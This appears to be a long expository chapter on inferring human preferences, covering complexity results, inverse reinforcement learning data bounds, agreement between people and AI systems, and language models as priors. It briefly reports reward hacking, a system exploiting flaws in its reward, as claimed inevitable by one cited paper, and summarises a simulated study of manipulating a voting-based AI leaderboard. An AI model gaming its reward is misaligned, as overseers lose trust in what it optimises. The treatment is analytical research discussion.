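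According to Cen and colleagues, earlier work by Haupt and colleagues (2023) combined a mathematical model with survey answers. In the model, users exaggerate how their tastes differ from other people's, which particularly affects minorities. For example, a folk fan who also likes chart music might avoid playing it so that the system doesn't treat them as a typical listener.

Collecting more data under one algorithm may not show how people would respond to another. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a similar result for cases such as poachers who adapt to a ranger patrol but don't try to mislead anyone. Even unlimited observations of the poachers under one fixed patrol may not reveal enough about their aims to plan a better patrol, so the paper proposes varying the patrol deliberately.

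Public rankings of AI models give voters a clearer reason to misreport their preferences. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes determine the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could move a chosen model up or down if the site lacked defences. The researchers tested this in an offline simulation, not an attack on the live site, and worked with the site's developers on protections. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a separate study which argues that the ranking favours large providers because of how the site is run, not because of dishonest voting. The ranking's operator disputes this. Some people may also give false feedback to damage a system, and methods designed for self-interested annotators may not stop them.

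Much less is known about paid annotators. Research on strategic annotators is mostly about what they could gain by misreporting, and there is little field evidence on whether they do. The findings about music listeners may not apply to them. A listener's behaviour shapes the recommendations they receive, while an annotator is one of many contributors to a system they may never use, and may care more about finishing quickly. An experiment like the one with the music player could test this by showing annotators the same answers but telling them different things about how developers will use their labels.

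## The computing cost of finding preferences that fit observed choices

Even when people answer honestly, an observer who has collected their answers must calculate which preferences fit them. Some versions of this calculation take a fraction of a second, but for others nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every input.

### Easy cases

Suppose Anna has chosen one dish from every possible menu made from twenty dishes, which is more than a million menus. Her choices obey the weak axiom of revealed preference if, having once picked soup from a menu that includes pie, she never picks pie from a menu that includes soup. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) describes a simple way to find her ranking in that case. The observer looks up what she chose from the full menu and ranks it first, then ranks second what she chose from the other nineteen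 dishes, and so on, until nineteen look-ups have ranked all twenty dishes.

Few records cover every menu, and when some menus are missing, the weak axiom does not guarantee that a ranking fits the choices. Suppose the record shows only that Anna picked soup over pie, pie over salad, and salad over soup. These three choices obey the axiom, but no ranking fits them, contrary to Apesteguia and Ballester's statement that the axiom guarantees a ranking for incomplete records too. The observer has to check for such loops, which a computer can also do efficiently.

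Inverse reinforcement learning is easy too if the environment is small and the observer knows both the environment and the person's complete policy. Recall the person who walks from home to a café and stays there, with γ = 0.5. Let a be the unknown reward for staying at home, b for walking to the café, c for staying there and d for leaving. Following the policy is worth c + c/2 + c/4 + …, or 2c, from the café and b + c from home. The policy is optimal if departing from it for one step never helps:

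a + ½(b + c) ≤ b + c

d + ½(b + c) ≤ 2c

Any four numbers that satisfy both inequalities fit the behaviour. The inequalities are linear because the observer already knows what the person does and doesn't have to find the best policy for each candidate reward. Ng and Russell's linear program contains one such inequality for each alternative action in each state. With 1,000 states and five actions, it has 4,000 inequalities, which is a routine size. But a building with thirty doors, each open or closed, has more than a billion states, so with five actions the program would have more than four billion inequalities.

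### Explaining contradictory choices

When no single ranking fits a person's choices, an economist can look for several that together do. In 2002, Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed finding the smallest set of rankings in which every choice is the best available option according to at least one ranking. The rankings might correspond to different moods or occasions.

Suppose a canteen has five dishes arranged in a circle. Each day it offers a different dish and its two neighbours, and over five days Omar always takes the middle one. If soup and pie are neighbours, he takes soup over pie on one day and pie over soup on another, so no single ranking can explain both choices. The same is true for every pair of neighbouring dishes. Two rankings would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible because five is odd, so it takes three rankings to explain all his choices.

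Apesteguia and Ballester (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, show that finding the fewest rankings that together explain a person's choices is intractable in general. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a computer can check a proposed solution efficiently. Their proof uses a problem equivalent to seating guests at as few tables as possible without putting two who have quarrelled at the same table. Each guest is represented by a dish and a menu. The menu contains that guest's dish, the dishes of everyone they have quarrelled with, and one dish that appears on no other menu. From each menu, the person picks the dish of the guest it represents. If two guests have quarrelled, each one's dish is chosen over the other's on one menu, so no single ranking explains both choices. If nobody in a group has quarrelled with anyone else in it, a ranking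 with all their dishes at the top explains every choice from their menus. A fast method for finding the fewest rankings would therefore also find the fewest tables.

The difficulty depends partly on whether the record of choices has gaps. If a person picks exactly one option from every possible menu, the number of steps needed to try all combinations of rankings is the amount of data raised to a slowly growing power. Apesteguia and Ballester take this as a sign that the problem is not NP-complete when the record is complete. But the improvement comes from measuring the work against a much larger record, which lists about a million menus for twenty dishes. They leave open how hard the problem is when a person may choose several options as equally good.

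Another approach is to treat some choices as mistakes and discard as few as possible. Suppose a shopper buys only bread and milk. One week a loaf costs $1 and a bottle of milk $2, and they buy one loaf and two bottles for $5. Another week the prices are reversed, and they buy two loaves and one bottle for $5. Each week they could have bought the other week's basket for $4, so the two purchases reveal opposite preferences. Discarding either purchase removes the contradiction, but the purchases alone don't show which one was the mistake.

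Boodaghians and Vetta, in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, find exactly where this problem becomes hard. With two goods, every loop of revealed preferences includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, so it is enough to discard purchases until no contradictory pair remains. Discarding as few as possible is NP-hard for arbitrary patterns of pairs, but they prove that with two goods the pattern always has a structure for which an efficient algorithm exists.

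With three goods, choices can form a preference loop even when no two of them contradict each other. In this example, one item costs $2 in a given week and the others cost $1.

| Week | Item that costs $2 | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other baskets that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread | 1 bread, 2 milk | $4 | Week 2: $3; week 3: $5 |
| 2 | Milk | 1 milk, 2 eggs | $4 | Week 3: $3; week 1: $5 |
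| 3 | Eggs | 2 bread, 1 egg | $4 | Week 1: $3; week 2: $5 |

The shopper prefers the first basket to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Discarding any one week's purchase breaks this loop. In a long record many loops overlap, and discarding one well-chosen purchase may break dozens of them. Boodaghians and Vetta prove that finding the smallest set of purchases to discard so that no loops remain is NP-complete with three goods.

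Accepting an approximate answer does not always make the problem easier. If there are at least as many goods as purchases, the revealed preferences can form any pattern. Boodaghians and Vetta report that in that case no efficient method can guarantee that the number of discards stays within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Their result assumes the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about how hard some problems are to approximate.

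### Households, groups and games

Contradictory purchases may also come from two people who are each consistent. If Anna and Omar share a household, the basket with more milk may have been for her and the basket with more bread for him. In *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior*, Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues (2015) ask whether a researcher can divide every basket between two people so that each person's share is consistent over time.

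With only two purchases and no information about who consumed what, a consistent division always exists, because each person can have one whole basket. Checking a proposed division of a longer record is also easy, since it only requires looking for loops in each person's shares. But each basket can be divided in infinitely many ways, and a division that removes a loop for Anna may create one for Omar. Talla Nobibon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a consistent division exists is NP-complete.

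*The computational complexity of rationalizing Pareto optimal choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2014) considers groups that choose Pareto-optimal options. An option is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If the record contains only some of the optimal options from each menu, an observer can always find preferences that fit it, because giving two members opposite rankings makes every option Pareto optimal. Deciding whether any preferences fit the record is NP-complete if the record contains all the optimal options, or if the observer already knows something about the members' preferences.

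In games, the computing needed to find preferences that fit depends heavily on what the observer assumes about outcomes that did not occur. Suppose Anna and Omar each go to the café or the park. When both are free to choose, they meet at the café. When Anna can go only to the park, Omar goes there too. If both outcomes are Nash equilibria, neither person would have done better by going elsewhere alone. For instance, Omar must like joining Anna in the park at least as much as sitting in the café without her. Each such conclusion simply compares two outcomes, and a test much like the search for loops can check whether the comparisons are consistent.

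Galambos (2018), in *Descriptive Complexity and Revealed Preference Theory*, shows that the problem becomes harder if the observer also assumes that these were the only equilibria. Under that assumption, meeting in the park was not an equilibrium when both were free to choose, so at least one of them would have wanted to leave. The second outing rules out Omar, so Anna must prefer the café without him to the park with him. A larger record may leave many such either-or questions open, and forty of them allow about a trillion combinations of answers. Galambos proves that deciding whether any combination is consistent is NP-complete even with two players.

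### Inferring goals from actions

To infer a goal from actions, an observer has to work out what someone with that goal would do. Picking up a key in a maze suggests that a person wants the gem behind a locked door only if fetching the key is part of a sensible route to the gem. The observer therefore has to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate goal. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) that computing the best plan for every possible goal in advance is intractable in all but the simplest settings.

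An observer can reduce the work by assuming that people plan only a little at a time. According to Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the cost of exact inference is then proportional to

G × B × T

where G is the number of possible goals, B is the limit on planning at each step, and T is the number of steps observed. Doubling the number of goals only doubles the work, but there may be a great many goals. In their experiment, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and just 9 to 11 blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. The number grows faster still when goals combine independent parts. If a cook may want to make any combination of twenty dishes, there are more than a million possible goals.

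People's choices also depend on their beliefs, and keeping track of those beliefs takes computation of its own. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, study a formal model of this task. The model contains a set of possible situations, specifies which of them each person considers possible, and updates both after every event. In a standard example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The update has to cover both the possibility that Anne moved the marble without Sally's knowledge and the possibility that it stayed where it was. The problem is to decide whether a statement such as "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" is true after all the events.

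Van de Pol and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems in this class. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

Van de Pol and colleagues find that the problem is NP-hard even with one person and no nested beliefs (such as what Anna thinks Omar thinks she wants). Limiting the depth of nesting did not make it tractable in any case they settled, although they left two combinations of restrictions open. It becomes tractable if there are few events and each could have happened in only a few ways. If each event has two possibilities, the model can grow to eight times its original size with three events and about a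 million times with twenty.

They conclude that the hardness probably comes from reasoning about change, which isn't specific to reasoning about people. People may still find deeply nested beliefs difficult for other reasons, such as limited working memory. The model also leaves out desires, so the hardness result applies to only one part of inferring what someone wants.

### Combining rankings

Even when an observer knows everyone's ranking, combining the rankings can take a lot of computation. Kemeny's rule picks the collective ranking that has the fewest disagreements with individual rankings, counted across all people and all pairs of options. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 65 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. The ranking B over C over A disagrees with 35 per cent of people on B and C, 30 per cent on C and A, and 60 per cent on A and B. These add up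 to 125, the lowest total of the six possible rankings.

Kemeny's rule in effect breaks majority cycles by overriding as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, much as an economist discards the fewest purchases to break loops in a shopper's record. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. A computer can try all of the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten options, but thirty options have far too many rankings to try.

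Other rules avoid the problem. Borda scores need only addition. A linear program can find a maximal lottery, because requiring that no answer beats the lottery on average adds one linear inequality per answer. In the example, the lottery picks A with probability 3/9, B with probability 4/9 and C with probability 2/9. A computer can solve such a program for thousands of listed answers, but a language model can produce far more texts than anyone could list, so the method applies directly only to a shortlist.

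### How far the worst case matters

A problem can be NP-hard even if hard inputs are rare. Talla Nobibon and colleagues tested how often they occur using data on working couples in the Netherlands. Their exact method solved household problems with up to 120 observations within ten minutes on a desktop computer, or up to 60 under a stricter definition of consistency. Most studies of this kind use fewer observations. With no time limit, their approximate method, which repeatedly adjusts a proposed division, found a consistent division for the whole set of more than 500 observations.

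This is good evidence that economists can study households despite NP-completeness. But the approximate method can return only "yes" or "undecided", so it can never show that a household is inconsistent. The data also partly explain its success. Talla Nobibon and colleagues note that most records pass the test when nobody knows who consumed what, and a problem with many solutions is often easier to solve.

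People often infer each other's preferences successfully in everyday life, which is another reason to doubt that computational hardness matters much. Someone who sees a friend open the fridge guesses at once that the friend wants a snack. Van de Pol and colleagues argue that because human brains have limited resources, an intractable model of an ability probably describes something more general than what people do. The model may still be broadly right, and researchers can look for the restrictions that make real cases manageable.

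The block-stacking experiment suggests how people keep the task small. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and their co-authors asked 100 people to guess words as the blocks moved. When the letters "ink" are in place, "pink" comes to mind. If the next move puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone who wanted that word would not cover a letter they needed. The researchers compared people's guesses with those of a program that generates a few likely words, checks whether the moves make sense for each, and drops those that fit badly.

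This program matched people's guesses slightly better than an exact calculation over every possible word, even when it considered only two candidate words at a time. Its overlap with their guesses was between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of candidates, compared with 0.31 for the exact method. More tellingly, people and the program made similar mistakes. When early moves pointed to the wrong word, both kept guesses such as "atom" and "custom" for too long. People's speed is compatible with the hardness results because their answers are approximate and some inputs mislead them.

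Similar shortcuts help machines. A method that Zhi-Xuan, Mann and their co-authors developed in 2020 keeps a sample of guesses about a person's goal and current plan, and extends a plan only when the person has acted beyond its end. In a maze with three possible goals, the method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard Bayesian version of IRL. Three-quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time, while the standard method did no better than chance. In a simulated attack on computer servers, with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states, the new method ranked the true goal first 87 per cent of the time at the same point, compared with 5 per cent, again chance, for the standard method.

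The advantage disappeared in a small taxi problem with 125 states, where the standard method was faster and, late in the path, more accurate. All the tests used a fixed list of at most 20 goals. A short list greatly reduces the computation, but a system that uses one can't infer a goal that its designers left out.

Noisy choices can reduce the computation needed to infer preferences because, as in the café example, they show how much better one option is than another. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, such as a shop that sets prices and a customer who decides what to buy. Suppose one response is always worth 1 to the follower and another is always worth 0.9. A Boltzmann-rational follower with β = 7.6, a value Wu and colleagues take from experiments with people, picks the second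 about 32 per cent of the time. The leader can calculate the gap of 0.1 from that percentage and β.

The leader can recover all the payoff gaps that affect the follower's behaviour by observing response probabilities for enough different strategies. The calculation is a convex optimisation problem, for which efficient methods exist. Wu and colleagues contrast this with work on perfectly rational followers, where the leader may need exponentially many observations in the worst case. Their method mainly reduces the amount of data needed, but it requires the leader to know β.

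Noise doesn't always make the computation easier. If a shopper never errs, searching for loops is enough. The problem became NP-complete with three goods when it allowed arbitrary mistakes and required finding the fewest. Boltzmann noise is easier to handle because its formula gives the probability of each mistake, so the observer doesn't have to decide which choices to discard. If people's mistakes follow another pattern, the convex problem is still easy to solve but may give the wrong preferences.

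### What hardness means for AI systems

If no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly and quickly, as is commonly believed, then no AI system can do so for these problems, however capable it is. Faster hardware may not help much. If each extra observation doubles the running time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more observations in the same time. The same limit applies to economists and psychologists who work on the problem, so it gives no reason to think that people can infer preferences in a way that machines can't.

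Each of these theorems concerns a precisely stated task, and developers can often choose a different one, so the results do not show that AI systems cannot learn what people want. Developers can fit a noisy model instead of minimising the number of mistakes, or use a maximal lottery instead of a Kemeny ranking. These choices change the answer as well as the computing time. A Kemeny ranking and a maximal lottery treat the same majorities differently, so developers who switch rules to save computing time are also making a decision about fairness.

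An approximate search may run out of time before it finds preferences that explain a person's choices, even if those choices are consistent. A system that treated the failed search as proof that the person is irrational might start correcting choices that were not mistakes.

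## Data, questions and prior knowledge needed to learn preferences

Even an observer with unlimited computing power would need data, and how much depends on what they want to learn and what they already know. A hundred comparisons are enough to tell which of two answers is better if their true scores differ by 1, but a reward function covering many states has far more unknowns.

### Estimating every reward that fits

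Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much data is needed to learn the full set of reward functions that make a person's policy optimal. The observer can pick any state and action, and sees which state follows and what the person would have done in the chosen state. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. The estimated set is accurate to ε if every reward function in either the true or the estimated set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε for any state, action and step.

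Suppose the environment works the same way at every step. For any method that achieves this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a problem on which it needs an average of at least

(1/512) × (H²·S·A/ε²) × (½·log(1/δ) + S/5)

observations. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps before the decision problem ends, and log is the natural logarithm. The bound applies when S is at least 9, A at least 2, H at least 12 and δ at most 1/32. With 100 states, five actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 870,000 observations. If the effects of actions can change from step to step, a similar bound gives about 8.7 million.

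The formula comes from the freedom that potential shaping leaves. In a reward function that fits, the reward for an action is the value of the current state minus the average value of the next state, with a further deduction if the person never takes that action. These values can be as large as H, so an error in the transition probabilities can cause an error H times as large in the reward. To keep the reward error below ε, the observer must estimate the probabilities to within about ε/H. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so each of the S × A pairs of state and action needs about H²/ε² observations. The S/5 appears because the estimate must hold for every assignment of values to the next states.

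Almost all these observations are about the environment, not the person. The bound assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy. An observer who doesn't must also learn which actions the person ever takes. If the person takes each of these actions at least 10 per cent of the time, Metelli and colleagues' separate bound for learning the policy requires only about 1,100 observations in the same example. An observer who starts with an accurate model of the environment therefore needs far fewer observations.

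Assumptions that narrow the set of rewards can make the estimate of that set less stable. Suppose one path leads to a café 51 per cent of the time and otherwise to a park, while another leads to each half the time. A walker takes the first path. If rewards depend only on the place, the walker must like the café at least as much as the park, but an observer who estimates the 51 per cent as 49 will conclude that the walker likes the park at least as much as the café. Without that assumption, a small reward for the path itself could explain the choice, so the same error hardly changes the set. Metelli and colleagues find similarly abrupt changes in the estimate when they require rewards to stay the same over time, or the best action to be better than the others by a fixed margin.

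### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more encouraging result with a less demanding measure of error. They average errors over the states that a chosen policy would visit, so mistakes about states it never reaches don't count. When the observer has only recorded episodes, their method needs about

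H⁴·S·C·L/ε²

episodes if ε is small, leaving out constants and minor factors. C measures how poorly the records cover the chosen policy. It is 1 if the records come from the person's own behaviour and the chosen policy is also theirs. L measures the variety of reward functions under consideration, and is at most about S for the whole set.

Apart from L, this is similar to what ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data requires. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. Their method lowers the estimated reward of any action that rarely appears in the records, a precaution borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning. This stops a system from pursuing a reward that looks high only because of a sampling error.

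The result concerns the resources needed to estimate the set and does not reduce the ambiguity within it. The method also assumes that the person acts optimally and that the observer can list the states.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make stronger assumptions and prove that the error falls faster as demonstrations are added. They assume that the observer knows the environment, models the reward as a weighted sum of known features, and models the person as valuing variety. They measure how much worse the fitted model describes the person's behaviour than the best model of that form. In earlier guarantees, excess errors of this kind fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. They prove that theirs falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Cutting the error left after 100 demonstrations to a tenth then takes about 1,000 demonstrations,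 compared with 10,000 at the earlier rate.

The same rate applies to the squared error in the weights, so halving the error itself still takes four times as many demonstrations. Errors also count in this measure according to how much they affect behaviour. An error that doesn't affect behaviour adds nothing, so the measured error can approach zero while the observer still doesn't know about something the person cares about. The guarantees also hold when the model of behaviour is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the weights that fit best, which may not be the person's own.

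### Asking instead of watching

An observer learns a preference slowly from records that seldom include the situations that would settle it. Suppose Mei buys lunch whenever the price is below her limit, which is somewhere between $0 and $10. If the price varies at random in that range, her limit after n days lies between the highest price she has accepted and the lowest she has refused. That gap averages about $20/(n + 1), so narrowing it to a cent takes about 2,000 days. An observer who can set each day's price halfway between those two prices needs only ten days.

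The saving is this large only because Mei never errs. Suppose she instead follows the Boltzmann formula and chooses an option worth $1 more to her 73 per cent of the time. The observer then learns only about as much from one question about a price near her limit as from 2.5 questions about random prices, because even the best question gets an unreliable answer. If her β is ten times as large, one question near her limit replaces about 25 random ones. The observer must also know roughly where her limit is before asking about prices near it.

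Questions can also reveal actions that a person seldom takes. If someone takes an action on one visit in a hundred, an observer needs 299 visits for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Zhao and colleagues also study feedback on whether the person would ever take a given action. One truthful answer then replaces the 299 visits, and their bound no longer includes the part that allows for rare actions.

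An observer who can explore the environment and learn what the person would do in each state can fill other gaps in the records. Zhao and colleagues' bound then depends on the number of actions, A, instead of C, which has no upper limit if the records leave out situations that the chosen policy would visit. With people, exploring may mean asking about situations they have never faced. Someone asked whether they would move abroad for a better job, for example, may form a preference on the spot.

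### Agreement between people and AI systems

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long capable AI systems would take to coordinate with people. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), models this as a conversation between N agents, some human and some artificial, about M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world, and a function f gives each state a number between 0 and 1. For example, the state might be a patient's condition, and f might measure how well a treatment would work for it.

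The agents start with different beliefs and different information about the state. They repeatedly announce the value of f they expect and update their beliefs after hearing the others. They have agreed when, on every task, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can agree after about

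M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²·δ²)

messages, leaving out a constant. The first term is the cost of finding a common starting point for their beliefs, and the second is the cost of reaching agreement from there.

The first term grows linearly with D, but D doubles with every yes-or-no feature added to the description of the world, so 20 features give 1,048,576 states. With one task and two agents, the first term is then about 4.2 million messages, which would take seven weeks at one message per second. With 30 features, it would take 136 years at that rate. The second term doesn't depend on D, but with one task, ten agents and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to 100 billion messages.

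These figures are upper limits for one method, and a better method might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves that, for some tasks and starting beliefs, every method needs at least about M·N²·log(1/ε) bits for M tasks and N agents. If we ignore the constant factor, ten tasks and five agents with ε = 0.01 require about 1,700 bits, or a sentence or two of plain text. A million tasks and a hundred agents with the same ε require about 66 billion bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and recommends that people agree on a small set of objectives for AI systems.

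That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that the communication required grows in proportion to the number of separate tasks. It therefore grows exponentially only if the number of tasks does. D also appears in a lower bound, but only for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a common starting point in a particular way and no single bit can change their beliefs too sharply.

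The bounds also leave out structure that human preferences probably have. The framework treats each of the million combinations of 20 features as a separate state, and f can give each one any value. Suppose instead that each combination describes a holiday, and that someone's liking for it is a sum of contributions from its features. Then all million values can be calculated from 21 exact ratings, one for the holiday with none of the features and one for each holiday with a single feature. If every pair of features can also interact, 211 ratings are enough.

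Tasks can also share structure. Someone who wants trains to be punctual probably wants the same of buses, so agreement about one makes agreement about the other easier. If a million tasks all depend on the same 20 weights, counting them as a million separate objectives greatly exaggerates the difficulty. Nayebi recommends methods that exploit this structure. The theorems don't establish how much of it human values have, which is an empirical question.

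The numbers are larger for agents with limited computing power. In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents who start with common beliefs and discuss a single task could need so many calculations that the number has trillions of digits, even with ε and δ both at 0.5. This is again an upper limit for a particular method, which requires the agents' conversation to be hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners.

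Nayebi also proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed when agents estimate each other's beliefs by random sampling. This number can grow exponentially with D if the beliefs differ by a tiny amount, as they might over a very rare event. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable in large state spaces, and that oversight should focus on the most dangerous situations.

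That is sensible advice, but the proof supports it only weakly. If two agents have the same information and their beliefs differ so little, they expect almost the same value of f, so they already agree within any ordinary tolerance. The undetected difference matters only if the rare event is bad enough to count despite its tiny probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, that requires an extremely small ε.

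The agents can also agree on expected values without one having learned what the other wants. They share the function f and disagree only about the state, so to study preferences we would have to make the person's preferences part of the state. Suppose Anna enjoys soup only on cold days, her assistant believes she enjoys it only on warm days, and half of all days are cold. If f is the share of days on which she would enjoy soup, both expect it to be 0.5, but the assistant will serve soup on the wrong days.

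A separate task for each kind of weather would expose the disagreement, but it would also make M larger. Nayebi points out that f can also record which action is best, so that the agents agree about what to do. They can still agree and be wrong. If Anna is mistaken about what she would enjoy, a successful conversation may leave the assistant with the same mistake.

### What prior knowledge replaces

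Observers who know which preferences are likely need less data. If a million possible preferences are equally likely, finding the right one takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, because each answer can at best halve the number left. If the observer instead starts out giving the true preference a one-in-eight chance, three well-chosen questions can be enough. But an observer who gives it a one-in-a-billion chance may need 30 questions, more than with no prior knowledge.

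In the block-stacking experiment, knowing which goals are common helped, but it was not enough without reasoning about how someone would pursue them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared people with a program that drew its guesses from a very simple language model, which uses word frequencies to predict each letter from the few before it. They also tested this language model without the step that checks whether the moves make sense for each word. When someone stacked an M on an F, this version failed to account for the fact that "make" and "fake" had become less likely than "take". People and the full program were considerably more accurate than this version in scenarios designed to include such traps.

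### Language models as priors

Modern language models have learned a lot about what people want, because their training text includes product reviews, complaints, advice columns and novels. Without any data about a particular user, a model can predict that they would rather not have salt in their coffee or miss their train. One could therefore argue that the difficulty of inferring preferences largely disappears in practice.

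1. The theorems about ambiguity and the lower bounds on data allow for almost any combination of goals, errors and objectives.
2. Human goals and errors make up a tiny and highly structured part of these possibilities.
3. People have described that part in great detail, and language models have learned much of what they wrote.
4. A system therefore only has to find out which familiar pattern fits a particular person, and a few questions can usually do that.

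The model still had to get the information during training, but it is much easier to get there than by asking a particular person. Developers train models on trillions of words that people wrote for other reasons, while asking someone questions takes up that person's time. Even 66 billion bits is small compared with that much text.

The fourth step is weaker because a prior based on what most people want works worst for unusual people. Suppose a system starts out 99 per cent sure that a user wants short answers, but the user prefers long ones and chooses them 73 per cent of the time. Each choice of a long answer multiplies the odds that they prefer long answers by about 2.7, and each choice of a short one divides the odds by the same factor. It takes about ten choices on average for the evidence to outweigh the prior, and many users will make fewer.

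A high rate of correct predictions can hide this failure. If 80 per cent of users prefer short answers, a model that always predicts "short" will be right about 80 per cent of them without having learned anything about individuals, and wrong about everyone else. A test of whether a model can infer individual preferences therefore has to compare it with always guessing the majority preference, and should also account for how consistent people are. If someone repeats their answer 85 per cent of the time and is equally consistent on every question, nobody can predict their answers with more than about 92 per cent accuracy.

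Observing more choices won't correct a mistaken prior when the competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as with Omar's daily soup. A model that attributes the soup to habit does so because people tend to describe such cases that way. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs a normative assumption, and this model learned one from text rather than from a programmer. It may predict very accurately what people would call a mistake, but that doesn't show that they are right. For example, a model trained only on old manuals for schools would probably treat left-handed writing as a bad habit to correct.

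Lewis's reply to the complaint that charity rests on our own opinions can also be used to defend language models. But people disagree about many cases, such as whether someone who works 70 hours a week is devoted to the job or trapped by it. A model's starting assumption about such a person depends on whose writing it learned from and how developers trained it afterwards. The model can ask the person, but if they say they love their work, it still needs an assumption about whether people in that position know what they want.
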